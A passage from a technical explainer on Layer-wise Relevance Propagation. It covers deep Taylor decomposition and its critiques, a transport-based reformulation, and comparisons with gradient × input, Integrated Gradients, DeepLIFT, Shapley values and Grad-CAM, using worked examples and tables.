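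$$R_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k\Big)$$

This holds, for example, if the network's output is simply the sum of its hidden neurons. The derivation also assumes that the bias $b_k$ is zero or negative, and that the inputs are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. The root has to respect the same limit on the inputs. For an active neuron, the derivation has four steps:

1. Choose a direction. Shrink all inputs with positive weights by the same fraction $t$ and leave the others alone, so that $\tilde{a}_i = (1-t)\,a_i$ where $w_{ik} > 0$ and $\tilde{a}_i = a_i$ elsewhere.
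2. Check that there is a root on the way. At $t = 0$ the sum inside the ReLU is positive. At $t = 1$ only the negative contributions and the bias remain, so the sum is zero or negative. It must reach zero somewhere in between. A positive bias could keep the neuron active all the way, which is why the derivation excludes it.
3. Find the root. The sum falls by $t \sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+$ and started at $R_k$, so it reaches zero at $t = R_k / \sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+$.
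4. Multiply the derivative by the distance. The derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $w_{ik}$, taken on the side where the neuron is active. The distance $a_i - \tilde{a}_i$ is $t\,a_i$ for positive weights and zero for the rest.

With the $t$ from step 3, input $i$ receives $t\,a_i w_{ik}^+$, which is its message under the z⁺ rule. The neuron is linear from the input to the root, so there is no remainder and the derivation is exact for a single neuron.

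### Other roots, other rules

Nothing in these steps depends on the particular direction, apart from the check that it leads to a root. If we move along any direction $v$ instead, input $i$ receives the share $v_i w_{ik} / \sum_h v_h w_{hk}$. The neuron $h_1 = \max(0, 3x_1 - x_2)$ from the previous section has the value 1 at $(1, 2)$, and its roots form the line $x_2 = 3x_1$. Each rule stops at a different point on that line:

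| Rule | Path from (1, 2) | Root | Shares of $h_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | both inputs shrink towards zero in proportion | (0, 0) | 3 and −2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | the same, but $x_1$ shrinks at twice the rate | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| z⁺ | only $x_1$ shrinks | (0.67, 2) | 1 and 0 |
| $w^2$ | the shortest path to the line | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| $z^B$, inputs between 0 and 4 | $x_1$ moves towards 0, $x_2$ towards 4 | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.6 and 0.4 |

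Doubling these shares gives the messages that $h_1$ sent in the previous section, where its relevance was 2.

Montavon and colleagues choose between the roots based on which inputs are possible. If the inputs can be any real numbers, they use the nearest root, which yields the $w^2$ rule. If the inputs cannot be negative, the nearest root may be an impossible input, so the search follows the z⁺ path, which stays within the permitted range. For pixels, which have a lower and an upper bound, the search for the $z^B$ rule moves towards whichever bound reduces the neuron's activation.

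Their supplement derives LRP-0 in the same way, from the line between the input and the origin, at least when the bias is left out of LRP-0's denominator. But LRP-0 can produce negative scores, which they also rule out. They acknowledge that ruling these out amounts to assuming a model without contradictory evidence. The Taylor expansion allows the −2 in the first row, so the case for z⁺ over LRP-0 rests on that extra requirement.

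LRP-γ came later, in a 2019 overview by Montavon and others. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) restates it as the search direction in the table. LRP-ε fits the theory less well because it follows the path of LRP-0 but stops before reaching a root. With ε = 1, it stops at $(0.5, 1)$, where $h_1$ is still 0.5. The inputs receive 1.5 and −1, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining 0.5 of the relevance.

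### From one neuron to a deep network

In a deep network, a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it and no longer equals its activation. Montavon and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first is to train a small auxiliary model for the neurons of a layer, which predicts their relevance from the activations below and has the same form as the simple network above. The second needs no training, and it is the one that matters for LRP in practice. If the layer above used the z⁺ rule, the relevance of neuron $k$ is its activation times a positive factor:

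$$R_k = a_k c_k \qquad c_k = \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hl}^+} \, R_l$$

They argue that $c_k$ depends only weakly on the activations and treat it as a constant. The constant cancels out of the shares, so the one-neuron derivation applies again at each layer down to the input. All layers then use the z⁺ rule except the lowest, which can use the $w^2$ or $z^B$ rule.

Treating $c$ as constant can be a poor approximation when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the output neuron computes $\max(0, p - q)$ with $p = 3$ and $q = 2$. The z⁺ rule assigns the whole output of 1 to $p$, so $c = 1/3$. If $p$ decreases while $q$ stays fixed, the relevance of $p$ reaches zero at $p = 2$, because the output does, whereas a constant $c$ would keep it positive until $p = 0$. The factor would be exactly constant if there were no negative weights or biases in the layers above.

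Montavon and colleagues first tested deep Taylor decomposition on pairs of handwritten digits. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9, and training kept its biases at or below zero. The method conserved relevance and produced no negative scores, as they had proved. The $z^B$ rule gave heatmaps that covered the whole digit but were somewhat blurred. On a network with two such layers, the trained and training-free versions gave heatmaps of similar quality, which is some evidence that the constant does little harm in a shallow network.

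Montavon and colleagues then applied the training-free version to CaffeNet and GoogleNet. These networks have positive biases, which the derivation doesn't allow, so they gave each positive bias a share of the relevance, as if it were a neuron. They also skipped the normalization layers. The heatmaps looked similar for both networks and marked sensible features, such as a shark's dorsal fin. The supplement compares them with heatmaps from the older, hand-picked LRP rules. Deep Taylor decomposition was more consistent across networks, but the older rules gave sharper heatmaps and assigned less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining that advantage to future work. None of these tests measured whether the networks relied on the highlighted pixels.

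### Do the roots lie where the theory needs them?

Deep Taylor decomposition became an argument for trusting LRP. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by Samek, that lists the "theoretical underpinning" of LRP among its main advantages. Sixt and Landgraf examine whether the theory justifies that trust.

They start from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which no neuron switches on or off. Within a region, the output is a linear function of the input and its gradient is constant, so the first-order expansion is exact. If the root lies in another region, the gradient there may differ completely from the gradient at the input, and there is no bound on the error. In the example above, lowering $p$ to zero crosses into another region at $p = 2$, where the output neuron switches off.

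The method is designed to work layer by layer to avoid both the search for a root of the whole network and the noise in the network's gradients. It is also meant to avoid roots that differ imperceptibly from the image, since these explain nothing. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the area in which a valid root can lie. Each layer's root must still stay within the linear region of the network above it, and these regions can be tiny in deep networks.

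They then distinguish two cases. Suppose first that the root points are locally constant, meaning that they stay put when the input changes slightly. To expand a layer, one needs the derivative of the relevance above it. That relevance is a gradient multiplied by the distance between the activation and its root. Within a linear region the gradient doesn't change, and here the root doesn't either, so the derivative is just the gradient. Repeating this through all the layers gives

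$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. With a root at zero and $R(0) = 0$, this is gradient × input. Constant roots are a reasonable choice, since one would have to search only once per region, but they bring back the gradient that the method was meant to improve on.

In the second case the root moves with the input, as it does under the z⁺ rule, so the derivative contains an extra term for the root's movement. Consider a hidden neuron with the value 3 and a root at 0. If the root stays fixed, the neuron's relevance rises by 1 for each unit its value rises. If the root moves up in step with the neuron, the relevance doesn't rise at all, and if it moves down twice as fast, the relevance rises by 3. The neuron has the same relevance in all three cases, but the layer below receives very different amounts. The theory does not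 restrict how the root moves, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can be used to justify any explanation.

That conclusion applies to the general theory. The 2015 version is narrower because it also requires full redistribution and no negative scores, which would rule out many strange choices. But the last three rows of the table above meet both requirements, and they give $x_2$ anywhere from 0% to 40% of the relevance. Montavon and colleagues use the range of possible inputs to choose between them, but Sixt and Landgraf reply that this range doesn't single out one root. They contrast this with Shapley values, the only method of dividing a total among contributors that satisfies four stated axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

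They also checked where the roots of actual rules lie. Their network had three layers of ten ReLU neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the roots explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a linear region, so the test was biased in the theory's favour. Even so, no rule passed for all roots. For one rule, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% gave exactly the same network output as the input, so moving to these roots could not account for the output at all.

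The result from this tiny, untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often roots fall outside the input's linear region in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse there, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions, but each layer would then add a higher order of derivative to the expansion.

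Another of their objections seems weaker. The 2015 paper uses the bias condition to guarantee a root at the origin, and they point out that the origin is often invalid. For $\max(0, x - 1)$, both the value and the gradient are zero at the origin, so an expansion there would explain nothing. However, the derivation of the rules uses the nearest root on the path, $x = 1$, and takes the gradient from the active side, which works for a single neuron.

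The method's own papers had already acknowledged some of this. The 2015 paper calls its constant factor an approximation. It also says that one cannot list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply part of the definition. The 2019 overview advises users to inspect the network's layers and to ask people which explanation they find easiest to understand. These statements suggest that the theory motivates good rules without guaranteeing them.

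Supporters also defend the rules with empirical results. In their CLEVR-XAI study, Arras and colleagues cited the z⁺ rule's strong results in response to an earlier criticism by Sixt and others that such heatmaps lose information from the upper layers. They suggested that the loss might dominate only in networks with very many layers. Good heatmaps are a reason to use a rule, but they don't fix a gap in its derivation.

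### Relevance as a transport problem

A more recent proposal, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026), uses no root points. It treats relevance as a flow through the network, from the output back to the inputs. The messages $R_{i \leftarrow k}$ are the amounts that flow along the connections. Conservation becomes a constraint on the flow, with biases counted as extra inputs.

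Many flows satisfy this constraint. To choose one, they need a reference $\rho_{ik}$, a number for each connection that comes from the forward pass, such as the contribution $a_i w_{ik}$. They then look for the flow that divides relevance in proportions as close as possible to those of the reference. Their measure of closeness is relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions agree and positive otherwise:

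$$\sum_k n_k \sum_i p_{ik} \log \frac{p_{ik}}{q_{ik}} \qquad p_{ik} = \frac{|R_{i \leftarrow k}|}{n_k} \qquad q_{ik} = \frac{|\rho_{ik}|}{\sum_h |\rho_{hk}|}$$

Here $n_k = \sum_h |R_{h \leftarrow k}|$ is the total size of the messages that neuron $k$ sends. The signs of the messages must also follow the pattern of the reference. If the reference has a nonzero sum at every neuron concerned, exactly one flow makes the whole expression zero, and it gives each input $i$ the share $\rho_{ik} / \sum_h \rho_{hk}$.

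Using only the positive contributions as the reference gives the z⁺ rule, and using the signed contributions gives LRP-0. At $h_1$, whose contributions are 3 and −2, the signed proportions are 60% and 40% with opposite signs, so a relevance of 2 can only be split into 6 and −4. LRP-αβ corresponds to a weighted mixture of the two signs. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the constraint rules out the surplus relevance seen in the previous section, and LRP-αβ reduces to z⁺.

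This is tidier than the Taylor argument and holds exactly at any depth. It also covers networks whose output jumps, such as those that route each input to one of several subnetworks. But the optimisation adds very little, because the best flow just copies the proportions of the reference, so the minimum is always zero. The method still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of the reference instead of the root point. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee a faithful result.

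They also propose Sinkhorn relevance propagation, a version whose optimum is less obvious. It compares the amounts on all connections at once instead of the proportions at each neuron. Suppose one input feeds two hidden neurons equally, and these contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The z⁺ rule sends relevances of 4 and 1 through them. The Sinkhorn version also takes the equal contributions in the lower layer into account, and sends about 3.33 and 1.67. However, its result depends on the scale of the hidden neurons. If the first neuron's activation becomes nine times as large and its outgoing weight nine times as small, the network still computes the same function. The relevance through that neuron rises to about 4.29 in the Sinkhorn version but stays at 4 under the z⁺ rule.

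Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. To measure faithfulness, they blurred 200 photographs in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, once starting with the most relevant patch and once with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two output curves, and higher is better. On another 200 photographs, of cats and dogs, they measured how much of the absolute relevance fell on the animal.

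| Rule | Share taken by biases | Faithfulness | Relevance on the animal | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.11 |
| z⁺ | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 0.16 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1, with the fallback | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.26 |
| Weights set by each neuron's activity | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn, positive contributions | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 22 |
| Sinkhorn, with negative contributions | 40% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 93 |
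| Random scores | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

Every rule conserved the output up to rounding error, but their faithfulness ranged from almost random to 0.431. Meeting the constraint and minimising the entropy are therefore poor guides to whether a heatmap is faithful. LRP-0's low score should be interpreted cautiously, because its values alternate in sign from pixel to pixel and largely cancel within a patch. It was also the least stable rule. Tiny random changes to the image altered its map by 1.5%, compared with at most 0.11% for the others. This fits a result in the paper that LRP-0 can jump when a ReLU switches on, while the z⁺ rule stays continuous. The Sinkhorn versions were no more faithful than the z⁺ rule and took more than a hundred times as long.

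The fourth row is a new variant of LRP-αβ in which more active neurons send more of their relevance to the inputs that excited them. It was slightly less faithful than the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 but the most faithful of the rules tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network whose hidden values can be negative. On that network, the z⁺ rule lost part of the output. The best reference therefore depended on the network, and a faithfulness test was needed to identify it.

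## How do LRP scores differ from gradients and other attributions?

Several other methods score each input feature, and many of the differences between their scores and LRP's arise because the methods measure different things. As the linear model in the first section showed, the gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed slightly, whereas a decomposition such as LRP divides the current output among the input features.

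A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, while an LRP score measures how much that input contributed to the output. In a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives this contribution. The simplest LRP rule, LRP-0, produces the same product in ReLU networks, even though they are not linear.

### LRP-0 equals gradient × input

In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, LRP-0 gives every neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

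$$R_k = a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

The proof works down from the output:

1. Start at the top. The output neuron has the relevance $f$, and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1, so the formula holds there.
2. Go down one layer. Suppose the formula holds for all neurons $k$ of some layer. Under LRP-0, neuron $i$ in the layer below receives
$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k} \, a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} \qquad z_k = \sum_h a_h w_{hk} + b_k$$
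3. Cancel. An active neuron has $a_k = z_k$, so the two cancel. An inactive neuron has $a_k = 0$, so its term disappears. This leaves $a_i \sum_k w_{ik} \, \partial f / \partial a_k$, summed over the active neurons only.
4. Apply the chain rule. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't, so this sum is the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_i$. The formula therefore holds for neuron $i$ as well.

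At the input layer, this gives $R_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which is gradient × input. The example network from the section on propagation rules, $f = 2\max(0, 3x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, has the gradient $(7, -1)$ at the input $(1, 2)$. Multiplying this elementwise by the input gives $(7, -2)$, the LRP-0 scores.

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar proof, which also covers max-pooling with the winner-take-all rule. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) credits the result to that paper and to *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans and others, 2016). A follow-up to the first paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017),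 describes the two methods as equivalent "within a scaling factor". The factor is 1 if relevance starts from the logit, as it does here.

Ancona and colleagues also extended the result to other activation functions. When ε is negligible, LRP-ε equals the input times a modified gradient, in which $\varphi(z)/z$ replaces the slope $\varphi'(z)$ of the activation function $\varphi$ at every neuron. For a ReLU, the two are the same. For the hyperbolic tangent, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, which is still reasonable. But the sigmoid function is 0.5 at zero, so its ratio grows without bound as $z$ approaches zero. At $z = 0.01$, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. In their experiments, LRP-ε did not produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid activations.

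The proof needs the bias in the denominator, since otherwise $a_k$ and $z_k$ don't cancel. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes a software package, defines its simple rule this way. The scores then no longer add up to the output. With the present set of neurons active, the output is linear in the inputs and biases together:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}$$

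LRP-0 gives the features only the first sum. The second can be large, as it was in Gibaru and Nyiri's test on VGG-16.

### Noisy gradients and the rules that avoid them

Because of this equivalence, LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as the gradient, and Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) class it as a gradient method in *When Explanations Lie*. They write the gradient as a product of one matrix per layer, with the entries of inactive neurons set to zero. This product jumps when a neuron switches on or off, even though the output changes smoothly.

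In the example network, suppose $x_2$ stays at 2 while $x_1$ rises past 2/3, where $h_1$ switches on. The output changes continuously, passing through about 2.67, but the gradient jumps from $(1, 1)$ to $(7, -1)$ and the LRP-0 scores jump from about $(0.67, 2)$ to $(4.67, -2)$.

The jumps can multiply with depth. The function $2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - 0.5)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Stacking ten copies, so that each takes the previous one's output as its input, gives a function that still stays between 0 and 1 but has 1,024 straight pieces, with slopes alternating between +1,024 and −1,024. Trained networks are rarely this extreme, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the gradients of deep networks come to resemble white noise. This is the "shattered gradients" problem mentioned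 earlier.

One remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. If the average keeps the signs, it is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. According to Samek and colleagues, LRP also smooths the gradient, but within a single backward pass. To see how, write the relevance of a neuron as $R_i = a_i c_i$. Without biases, LRP-γ computes the factors $c_i$ as follows:

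$$c_i = \sum_k (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+) \, \frac{a_k}{\sum_h a_h (w_{hk} + \gamma w_{hk}^+)} \, c_k$$

With γ = 0, the fraction is 1 for active neurons and $c_i$ is the gradient. With a positive γ, the fraction shrinks gradually to zero as neuron $k$ approaches the point where it switches off, because $a_k$ goes to zero while the denominator stays positive. The z⁺ rule and LRP-ε with a sizeable ε have the same effect, so all three rules break the equivalence with gradient × input. The $w^2$ and flat rules depart further, since their shares don't depend on the input values. The $z^B$ rule uses the input values but measures them from their lowest or highest possible value instead of from zero.

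Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how much the choice of LRP rule matters in a small ReLU network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations often used as a simple model of chaotic weather. Over 500 states, the signed scores of gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with those of LRP-ε and LRP-γ, but only 0.68 with those of the z⁺ rule. They applied LRP-γ and the z⁺ rule in only one layer each, with LRP-ε in the others, so using either rule throughout would probably produce scores that differ more from gradient × input. Plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with all these methods (between −0.08 and 0.02), so the output's sensitivity to a small change in an input was almost no guide to the share of the output that these methods assigned to that input.

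### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

A gradient can also be too small. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives $x$ a score of zero, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. LRP has the same problem, because all the relevance goes to the bias of 1 and the inactive hidden neuron passes none down to $x$ under any of the usual hidden-layer rules.

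Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method.

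DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in their 2016 paper, also uses a baseline but needs only one backward pass. It first runs the baseline through the network and records every neuron's sum $z_k^0$ and activation $a_k^0$. Its rescale rule then replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio between the change in activation and the change in the sum:

$$C_i = (x_i - x'_i)\, m_i \qquad m_i = \sum_k w_{ik} \, \frac{a_k - a_k^0}{z_k - z_k^0} \, m_k$$

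The multiplier $m$ is 1 at the output, and $C_i$ is the score of feature $i$. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, this ratio is the neuron's average slope along the straight path, so DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree exactly. In deeper networks the two methods can differ, because DeepLIFT multiplies average slopes, while Integrated Gradients averages the product of the slopes. Ancona and colleagues found very high correlations between their scores in most tests, but not in a recurrent network that multiplies signals.

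Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on artificial DNA sequences that belonged to the positive class only if they contained both of the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. In their published example, DeepLIFT gave both patterns large scores, while gradient × input missed GATA. In the later DeepLIFT paper, they again compared the method with gradient × input, partly because they knew of no LRP software that ran on graphics processors. These comparisons count against LRP-0 but not necessarily against the composites that practitioners recommend today.

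With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both give $(7, -2)$ on the example network, the same as gradient × input. They agree because the network has no biases, so scaling the input towards zero scales every hidden neuron in proportion. No neuron switches on or off, and the gradient stays the same along the whole path. With a bias of −0.5 at $h_1$, the output is 4. Gradient × input still gives $(7, -2)$, which adds up to 5. But $h_1$ now switches on only halfway along the path, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both give $(4, 0)$.

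The choice of baseline affects the scores as much as the choice of method. If the baseline for the example network without biases is $(0, 2)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, both methods give $(3, 0)$, because $x_2$ equals its baseline value. For the same reason, a black baseline image gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model relies on those pixels being dark. Sarpong and Commey list the average image, a blurred copy and a random sample of training images as alternatives.

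LRP doesn't require the user to choose a baseline, but most of its rules have one built in, because a feature with the value zero receives no relevance. Higgs and colleagues point out that if the inputs have been standardised, zero is the average. A feature with an average value then receives no relevance, however the network uses it.

### Shapley values and Grad-CAM

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. Imagine that the features arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each is credited with the change in the output on its arrival. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders:

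$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. With a zero baseline, the absent features are set to zero. In the example network, adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 7, and adding $x_2$ then lowers it to 5. Adding $x_2$ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding $x_1$ then raises it by 3. The averages are 5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Although $x_2$ affects the output in both orders, its average is zero because the gain of 2 and the loss of 2 cancel.

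The formula does not specify how to treat absent features. Setting them to a baseline can produce inputs that never occur in reality. The alternative is to average over the values they usually take, given the features that are present. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches agree only when the features are statistically independent.

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that LRP-γ gets closer to Shapley values in practice when γ is larger, especially in the lower layers. In the example, LRP-γ matches the Shapley values exactly at γ = 1/3, where both give $(5, 0)$. At γ = 1 LRP-γ gives $(4, 1)$, so a larger γ can overshoot. No theorem gives the γ that comes closest in a given network.

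Grad-CAM produces a coarse map for image classifiers and has no baseline. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose neurons form a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each covering the whole image at low resolution. The score at position $p$ is

$$L_p = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_p^k\Big) \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_q \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_q^k}$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions. Each feature map therefore gets one weight, its average gradient. If two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their activations are 4 and 1 scores $0.5 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

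Grad-CAM is closely related to LRP. By the equivalence proof, if LRP-0 stops at the layer Grad-CAM uses, position $p$ has a total relevance of $\sum_k A_p^k \, \partial f / \partial A_p^k$. Grad-CAM instead averages the gradient over all positions and discards negative totals, so its scores do not add up to the logit. The averaging can also give credit to positions that contributed nothing, so a variant called HiResCAM omits it. Grad-CAM doesn't apply to the example network, which has no feature maps.

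### What each pair of scores means

With a zero baseline, the methods give the example network these scores:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 7 | −1 | How fast would the output change if this input changed slightly? |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0 | 7 | −2 | What does each input contribute with the present neurons switched on? |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 7 | −2 | How much of the rise from the baseline is due to each input if all inputs grow together? |
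| Shapley values | 5 | 0 | How much does each input add on average if the inputs arrive in random order? |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | −2 | How much would the output fall if only this input were set to zero? |

Each of these pairs is a correct answer to its own question, but no pair could predict the effect of every removal. Removing the first input alone lowers the output by 3, and removing the second alone raises it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 5. Scores that matched the single removals would have to be 3 and −2, which add up to 1, not 5. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they compare (gradient × input, LRP-ε, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and leave-one-out) correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same scores.

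They also show the difference on a handwritten zero. When they deleted pixels one at a time, following the leave-one-out ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. A single pixel in the empty centre of the digit hardly matters, because its neighbours carry the same evidence, but the centre as a whole does matter.

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that we can learn little about the model from such disagreements unless the methods use the same baseline and define an absent feature the same way. By their standard, a mismatch between LRP and Shapley heatmaps is not evidence that either is faulty.

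### The disputed axioms

Some researchers try to choose between methods using axioms, properties that any good attribution should have. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values always satisfy it, and DeepLIFT does so unless the network multiplies signals. Conservation in LRP is meant to make the scores add up to $f(x)$, which is the same total only if the baseline $x'$ gives an output of zero. Sarpong and Commey say that gradient × input is complete only for linear models, but it is also complete for any ReLU network without biases, including the example.

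Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Gradient × input and LRP violate this on the flat function above. Second, a feature that has no effect on the function must receive a score of zero. LRP-0 satisfies this condition because the gradient for such a feature is zero, but the z⁺ rule can violate it. Suppose a network with non-negative inputs computes $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_2$, and outputs $\max(0, u - v)$. The output is always $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. At $(1, 1)$, the z⁺ rule passes all the relevance to $u$ and then divides it equally between the two inputs, so $x_2$ receives 0.5.

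The most contested axiom is implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) argued for it on the grounds that attributions should depend on what a network does and not on how it is built. Sundararajan and colleagues then gave a counterexample against LRP and DeepLIFT, using these two networks:

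$$f = \max\big(0, \; \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big) \qquad g = \max\big(0, \; \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

The only difference is whether the network subtracts 1 after the first ReLU or before it. Both have the same output for every input, and at $(3, 1)$ this output is 1. Working through the methods by hand with a zero baseline gives the following scores:

| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
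|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP-0, biases left out of the denominator | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP-0, biases in the denominator | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

The counterexample works against LRP-0 only if the biases are left out. With the biases included, LRP-0 is gradient × input, which depends only on the function the network computes, but its scores then add up to 2 instead of 1. In this example, LRP-0 can satisfy either completeness or implementation invariance, depending on how it treats biases, but not both. Including the biases does not make the z⁺ rule implementation invariant. It would give $x_2$ a score of zero in a network that passes $x_1$ straight to the output, but it gives $x_2$ half the relevance in the network with $u$ and $v$.

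Later summaries are less precise. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP and DeepLIFT as violating the axiom without mentioning the biases. Sarpong and Commey call the standard LRP rules and DeepLIFT's rescale rule invariant in one table and only conditionally invariant in another. They also restrict the equivalence between LRP-ε and gradient × input to networks without biases, although the original proofs allow biases. They cite Ancona and colleagues for a limit in which DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients coincide, but that paper reports only that one usually approximates the other well. Their survey is useful for its account of the assumptions behind each method, but less reliable on the conditions under which a result holds.

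LRP's defenders can reply that implementation invariance is the wrong requirement for explaining how a network reaches its output. The network with $u$ and $v$ adds $x_2$ and then subtracts it. An engineer might want to know this, because a fault in $v$ would let $x_2$ influence the output. An invariant method could never reveal it, because its scores depend only on the function the network computes.

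This defence is partly convincing, but it makes the scores a description of the network's internal computation. Relevance on $x_2$ is then no longer a sign that the output depends on $x_2$, although most people who look at a heatmap read it that way. The defence also doesn't justify every dependence on how the network is implemented. For example, merging a batch normalization layer into the layer before it can change the scores under the z⁺ rule, even though the network still uses its inputs in the same way. Canonization, described earlier, removes such differences.

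### Cost in forward and backward passes

| Method | Passes for one explanation with $d$ features |
|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward as far as the last convolutional layer |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad with $n$ noisy copies | $n$ forward, $n$ backward |
| Integrated Gradients with $m$ steps | $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
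| Leave-one-out | $d + 1$ forward |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^d$ forward |

These counts leave out some differences. LRP-αβ took more than twice as long as LRP-0 in Gibaru and Nyiri's test, and DeepLIFT can reuse the baseline's forward pass across images. Integrated Gradients typically takes 20 to 300 steps, according to Sarpong and Commey. They consider exact Shapley values generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, a number that already requires over a million forward passes. Methods such as KernelSHAP therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of feature sets.

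For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, leave-one-out takes 50,177 forward passes. Removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead reduces this to 197, but the heatmap then depends on the size of the patches. Ancona and colleagues show this on a photograph where only larger patches highlight the main subject. The amount of computation LRP needs hardly depends on the number of features, which makes it practical for large images and networks.

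## How can one test whether the scores are faithful to the model?

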